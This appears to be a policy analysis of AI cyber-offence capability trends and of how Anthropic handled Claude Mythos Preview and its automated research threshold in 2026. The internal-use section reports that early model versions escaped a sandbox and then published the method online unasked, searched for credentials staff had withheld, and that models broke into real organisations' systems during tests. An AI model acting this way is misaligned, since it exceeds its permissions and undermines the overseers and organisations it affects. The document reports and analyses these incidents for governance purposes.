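| Tasks a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Below 5% success in early 2023 | Above 60% in summer 2025 |

All these skills improved as models became more generally capable, which supports the idea of a common factor. But they reached expert level at different times. Models overtook biologists on written questions in early 2024, about a year before any model completed an expert-level cyber task. Two skills can be perfectly correlated and still become dangerous at different levels of general capability, so a general capability threshold that is right for one hazard could be much too high for another.

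Models' cyber skills have since improved faster. UK AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

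UK AISI notes that METR's results for ordinary software tasks imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months. One would expect this if hacking ability came largely from general programming ability. But this is fairly weak evidence, because two skills can grow at similar rates on average while individual models are far ahead on one of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

Mythos Preview is the best-studied departure from the cyber trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of Epoch's general method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead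 nearly triples that length.

Most of those benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise may have come from people searching harder.

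Earlier models were also already good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked free software project, had reportedly used several other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

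Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the cyber trend over time, but did not test whether the model's cyber ability was higher than its general ability would predict. This limits its use as evidence against a general threshold. If the model was also seven months ahead in general ability, a well-placed general threshold could have given warning in time. Epoch AI's review does show that a company can't safely predict cyber ability from a release date, and that "cyber ability" covers at least two skills, which can advance by different amounts in the same model.

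### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, give more direct evidence that a model can have strong general ability without equally strong cyber ability. In July 2026, it scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder. British and American government testers then gave it known security flaws and measured how far it could turn them into working attacks (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

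Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than its scores on popular benchmarks suggested. But The Decoder adds that it was also far behind in mathematics, so those benchmarks may have overstated its overall ability. If so, the gap between its general and cyber ability was smaller than it looked.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from that training because anyone would be able to download the model. It also tested a version trained with that material included. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

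A developer can evidently change a model's cyber ability by choosing its training data, which makes general ability a less reliable guide to it. But the cuts to training data removed only 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, about a sixth. Most of the improvement in hacking apparently came from training with no obvious connection to cyberattacks.

Over the same period, Kimi's score on one of Moonshot's tests of long coding tasks rose only from about 56% to 61% (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The gains on the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and scores on any test rise faster in the middle of its range than near either end. Still, a company watching only the coding score could easily have missed a very large change in hacking ability.

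Kimi K3.1 Pro also remained highly capable after the cuts. On 8 December 2026, UK AISI reported that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone can now download and modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Few benchmarks measure uplift. UK AISI measured it by asking people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who used only the internet. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. However, writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

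A model's score also depends on the tools and computing time it gets. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and the model's score on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup matched the old setup's performance with about 13% as much text processing. An attacker could make similar improvements after release without changing the model or its published general score.

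Cyber skills can change during development too. UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview from different stages of training, and only the later one completed the harder of the institute's two simulated networks. A company that tests an early version for cyber offence should repeat the test before release, even if the model has the same name and similar general capability scores.

Saturation is another problem, as OpenAI found when its cyber tests became too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the institute could not measure the limit of the model's ability. The institute has since built a better-protected network with no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Scores on a general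 index can therefore rise steadily across models while the success rate on an attack jumps from zero to 100%.

General ability is a poor guide to whether a model will help an attacker or misuse its own skills. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose dangerous actions and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *FUSE* (2026) covers 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology and finds that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how well they resist misuse.

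UK AISI found that general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. In one comparison, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for those of another model released six months later. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much work the developers put into their safeguards.

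## Two cases from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and the automated research threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was so good at hacking. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated research threshold, the strongest general trigger in the policy, but meeting the threshold added no duties specific to cyber offence. Much of the company's response to cyber risk that year therefore depended on its own judgement at the time.

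### From internal use to restricted release

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and dropped cyber operations from its list of hazards.

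An auditor should notice that timing, but the change doesn't seem to have spared Anthropic much work. The old policy had promised expert advice on cyber threats, some testing, and consideration of phased or tiered access. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview extensively and restricted access to it anyway. More importantly, the change dropped the company's stated aim of setting a cyber threshold in a later version of the policy, and such a threshold would have been useful for this model.

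The 24-hour review also missed many problems. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computer, and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for login credentials that staff had chosen not to give them. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated tests were poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems occurred.

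The policy's threshold for misaligned AI covers behaviour like this, but not the hacking skill that made it more dangerous. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also entered real organisations' systems during cyber tests in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). These incidents show that cyber harm can arise without a malicious user.

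On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. These organisations could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model with similar capabilities, although Anthropic couldn't know how long that head start would last.

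### What the cyber tests found

Anthropic and outside testers tried the model on several kinds of task:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 capture-the-flag challenges | Solved all of them on every one of ten attempts |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions | 83% on single attempts, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser into working attacks | Far more successful than Opus 4.6 |
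| Simulated corporate network | Complete an attack that would take an expert over ten hours | Succeeded, as no frontier model had before |
| Simulated industrial network | Complete an attack on systems that run physical equipment | Failed |
| Well-configured, updated sandbox | Find a new way to break out | Failed |

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash to start from and five attempts at each, 250 in all, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test also left out the browser's own sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

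The model's work on real software was more worrying. With little human guidance, it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in many cases built working attacks from them. The outside testers concluded that it could, by itself, attack at least small company networks with weak security. Their simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests give little evidence of how it would perform against well-protected targets. But the model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it run longer might have achieved more.

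On this evidence, Mythos Preview would probably have reached OpenAI's High level, because it removed obstacles to finding flaws and attacking at scale. It's less clear whether the model would have produced the outcome Meta describes, a break-in to a corporate network protected by best practice. A cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy would have helped only if the company had chosen suitable wording.

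### What the policy did assess

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the four threat models in its policy:

| Threat model | Anthropic's conclusion in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Risk very low but not negligible, with safeguards |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threshold not crossed; risk low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
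| Automated research | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

The system card covers the cyber tests in a separate chapter from the policy assessment. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy assessment alone contained no reason to withhold it. Anthropic had even concluded that the risk from novel weapons would still be low if it released the model to everyone.

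Anthropic applied real-time classifiers for biological weapons because its policy already set out what to do about that hazard. It did so even though it found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. Experts who tested the model thought it was very good at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which plans were feasible. In a trial with biology PhD graduates, nobody using the model produced a catastrophic scenario without critical flaws. The evidence on cyber offence was much clearer, but the policy didn't specify a response.

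This may be partly because the policy sets a much higher standard for a catastrophe than Anthropic's compliance framework for regulators, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could reach the lower standard much more easily. But in explaining the release decision, Anthropic cites the model's cyber skills and not the compliance framework, so the lower standard may not have affected the decision either.

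### Good judgement, or a gap in the policy?

Anthropic can reasonably claim to have acted well. It gave up selling its most capable model to the public because of a danger that its policy didn't require it to assess. Its response also suited the hazard. Anthropic monitored requests from Glasswing's defenders without blocking them. If it had adopted a rule in 2025 requiring classifiers to block hacking requests, the model might have been useless to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the announcement, also made clear that the company might pause deployment in circumstances that its formal commitments didn't cover.

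But a framework is supposed to govern decisions like this one. By Anthropic's assessment, the company could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, with its biological safeguards in place, and still complied with the policy. The policy did not specify which cyber results would be too dangerous or what would have to change before a wider release. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision, and they could not have pointed to a broken promise if Anthropic had decided the other way.

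These two assessments are compatible, because a company can make a good decision that its policy didn't require. Someone who trusts Anthropic's leaders may be content with their record, while someone who worries about a closer race with competitors in the future will want the company to make commitments in advance. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite somewhat weakens the case for advance commitments, since it showed that the company can withdraw written commitments when they become difficult.

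A cyber threshold would probably have made the most difference before the public announcement. It could have required cyber tests and tighter security, not just an alignment review, before staff began using the model widely. Under its own cyber threshold, OpenAI imposed stricter security on internal work when it could not rule out Critical skills in Astra. Early versions of Mythos Preview were escaping from sandboxes and looking for credentials during the six weeks before Anthropic announced any restriction.

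### The cyber safeguards after April

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect three kinds of request. "Prohibited use" includes building computer worms, which almost nobody has a good reason to do. "High risk dual use" includes developing attacks, and "dual use" includes looking for flaws. Anthropic planned to block prohibited requests and many or most high-risk ones in later models for the general public.

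Anthropic put this approach into practice with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only approved users could use Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore withheld some of the model's capabilities from the public, rather than the model itself.

| Date | Models | Access and cyber safeguards |
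|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Selected defenders only; monitoring without blocking |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable for everyone, with strong safeguards; Mythos for approved users |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Same division, but Fable users may look for flaws in source code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Same division; organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes |
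| 8 December | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | New blocks on codebreaking research, including for verified users |

By September Anthropic was selling the public a model that was better at hacking than the one it had withheld in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest overall cyber skills of any model the company had released. The safeguards had changed since April. Anyone who found a reliable way around Fable's classifiers would have roughly what Anthropic offers only to vetted users. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical way around them for Fable 5.1, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people had tried to find one.

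Anthropic also let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, a task in the lowest of its three risk categories, and blocked fewer harmless requests. It still kept a wider safety margin than it did for the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November models kept the same basic arrangement. The codebreaking blocks added in December apply even to verified security professionals. Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus but warned that they might obstruct some legitimate work in number theory.

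These changes seem sensible, but Anthropic made them without amending its framework, and it could have loosened the safeguards much further in the same way.

### Which document binds Anthropic to keep them

No public document clearly requires Anthropic to keep Fable's current cyber safeguards. Several create weaker obligations.

**The Usage Policy** restricts customers. Anthropic can rewrite it, as it did when it added codebreaking, and can decide how to enforce it.

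System cards and launch announcements describe the safeguards on particular models. They let outsiders notice a change from one model to the next, but they don't oblige the company to give the next model the same safeguards.

The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its rule about Risk Reports could protect cyber safeguards that Anthropic describes in them. Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. However, the company could still weaken a safeguard and explain the change months later.

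The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports when a new model is significantly more capable than the models already covered in its analyses of chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. A model that was much better only at hacking might not trigger this requirement.

The Frontier Compliance Framework is the strongest candidate, because it covers cyber offence and California can penalise Anthropic for breaking it. But Anthropic's public description doesn't identify the safeguards on Fable or the level of skill that would trigger them. If the framework requires only reasonable protection against cyber risk, Anthropic could replace these classifiers with quite different safeguards and still comply.

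### How Anthropic came to meet the automated research threshold

Anthropic saw signs of faster progress in the spring. The Mythos Preview system card reports that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the recent rate of progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Most of that range is above the threshold's factor of two.

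Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The company interviewed the people behind the faster progress, who said they had made the important advances without much help from AI. It also surveyed technical staff, whose answers suggested that the model made them about four times as productive. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if productivity rose about another tenfold.

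A simple model shows how far apart these two measures can be. Suppose that the rate of progress rises as a fixed power ε of productivity, and that a 40-fold productivity gain is needed to double it. Then

40^ε = 2, so ε ≈ 0.19,

and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by only

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times.

This illustration, which is not Anthropic's own calculation, shows how staff could feel that a model had transformed their work while the company remained well below the threshold.

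Outside evidence was also mixed. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to find the limit of its abilities. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter much in practice.

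Anthropic's public position then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing for investors | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model doesn't meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

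Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the company's plan to sell shares to the public, began this sequence. Zinner, who compared the versions, also noticed an addition to the warning that Anthropic might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. In the November versions, the warning adds that this had already happened to the company.

The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The threshold also allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. Critics were still unimpressed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his section on this part of the system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

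Relying on forecasts is reasonable because measurements of progress arrive late. Suppose that a company's monthly progress doubles on 1 January, and that the company looks at its average over the past twelve months. At the end of March the average is

(9 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 1.25

times the old rate. It reaches 1.5 at the end of June and 2 only at the end of December. A company that waited for the average to double would be a year late.

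However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

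According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. That alone wouldn't meet the threshold, which requires a doubling over the fastest long-term rate without significant help from AI, not over the previous year's rate.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 somewhat supports Anthropic's distinction between its current model and its future ones. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily checked answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

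### What the threshold triggers

Meeting the threshold activates two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to do some of them whatever its competitors do:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for dangerous behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining how they work internally;
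- improve its own testing until it finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its reward programme do.

The recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone, are much more demanding. They call for a safety argument that covers users backed by a powerful state, as well as malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic expects this would require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

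The effect on the two main misuse hazards is uneven:

| Measure | Biological weapons | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing theft | Makes it harder for a thief to take the model and remove its refusals | The same |
| Better tests of safeguards | Should strengthen the classifiers that the policy already requires | Helps if Anthropic includes its cyber classifiers |
| Logs of internal development | Limited effect on outside attackers | May reveal a model attacking systems from inside the company |
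| Recommended argument about all users | Extends the existing argument to state-backed programmes | Covers cyberattacks for the first time, if they could cause a catastrophe |

The new measures for biological weapons build on existing thresholds and safeguards, but Anthropic still has no level of skill in cyber offence at which it must test more, restrict access or delay a release. The recommended argument comes closest to filling this gap, but Anthropic could limit it to attacks that would destabilise global systems, which would leave out many attacks that hospitals and banks worry about.

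The way the policy connects its threshold to particular models is also a problem. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated research threshold. Its conditional promises to delay development use the same term. Anthropic has now met the threshold because of models it expects to build, but it maintains that Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet it. The company could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model yet, and that it needs an outside review only if the trust requests one.

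The promises to delay cover slightly more models, because they include those that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But they depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors or on those competitors' safety measures, and neither would be easy to establish. Anthropic's summary of its plans promises outside review at this threshold, but according to a footnote, the summary creates no separate plans. The simplest fix would be to apply the rules for highly capable models to the next Risk Report, whatever label Anthropic gives its current models.

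### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic told investors in the 10 November filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy's normal schedule, the next Risk Report is due between November 2026 and February 2027, and readers may have to wait for it to learn which planned measures are complete.

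Amodei announced more concrete steps on 30 November. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while it worked on security and alignment. The delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei's essay treats training and release separately, although CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

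Outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. That wait is the step most closely related to automated research, because it gives the company some time to find problems in a model before it influences its successors. Two weeks isn't long, given that the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview's early versions appeared in ordinary use after a successful review.

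The threshold may have influenced the training delay, which came only 20 days later, but the policy did not clearly require the delay. CyberScoop instead attributes it to concerns that, without matching safeguards, people would be more likely to misuse the new model and the model would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei also said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Cyber risk was again an important reason for Anthropic to hold something back, and the company again had no cyber threshold specifying when it would do so.

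The delay was also more than some observers had expected. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) had concluded from the October filing that the company would accept outside evaluators but wouldn't otherwise slow down on its own. The six-week delay is a modest exception, and Amodei presented it partly as an example for other companies. He would prefer a law letting a federal body decide when developers must pause training.

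OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another possible trigger for a pause, in which companies would set common limits on pretraining loss and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers teach it particular skills. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer discussed the proposal and published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

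Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. This is a serious weakness for cyber offence in particular, because two models with the same loss could have very different hacking skills if their developers trained them differently afterwards. A limit on loss might help slow AI development as a whole, but a company would still need direct cyber tests to decide who should use the finished model.

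### What two cases from one company can and cannot show

The Mythos Preview case shows that a developer can restrict a dangerous model without a named threshold for the danger, so omitting a threshold does not always lead to a reckless release. It also shows that a dangerous skill can arrive before a general trigger is met, in this case seven months before.

The cases can't show how often either thing happens. They are not independent, because largely the same leaders made both decisions within a few months under the same policy. Anthropic is also not a typical developer. It wrote the first frontier safety framework, markets itself partly on caution, and publishes far more about its models than most of its competitors. A company with the same gap in its framework and less interest in safety might have released Mythos Preview in April and advertised its hacking capabilities.

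It's also impossible to know what Anthropic would have done with a cyber threshold. OpenAI had one and restricted Astra in broadly similar ways, but the two companies differ in too many other respects for the comparison to be conclusive. A threshold might not have changed the outcome for Mythos Preview. Its main benefit might have been earlier protection during internal use, or simply a public explanation of when the restrictions could end.

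Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, so cautious decisions are easier to see than careless ones. The company had good reason to announce that it was withholding a powerful model. If it had released another model despite worrying cyber results, outsiders might never have learned that the decision was close. If Anthropic published both a threshold and the results, outsiders could compare the two.

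A harder test would be a case in which restricting a model did Anthropic much more commercial harm, for example if a competitor had already released a similar model and was taking its customers. Anthropic began Project Glasswing when it believed it had an unusually capable model, so it had time to give defenders a head start. That is only weak evidence about what it would do if it were behind its competitors.
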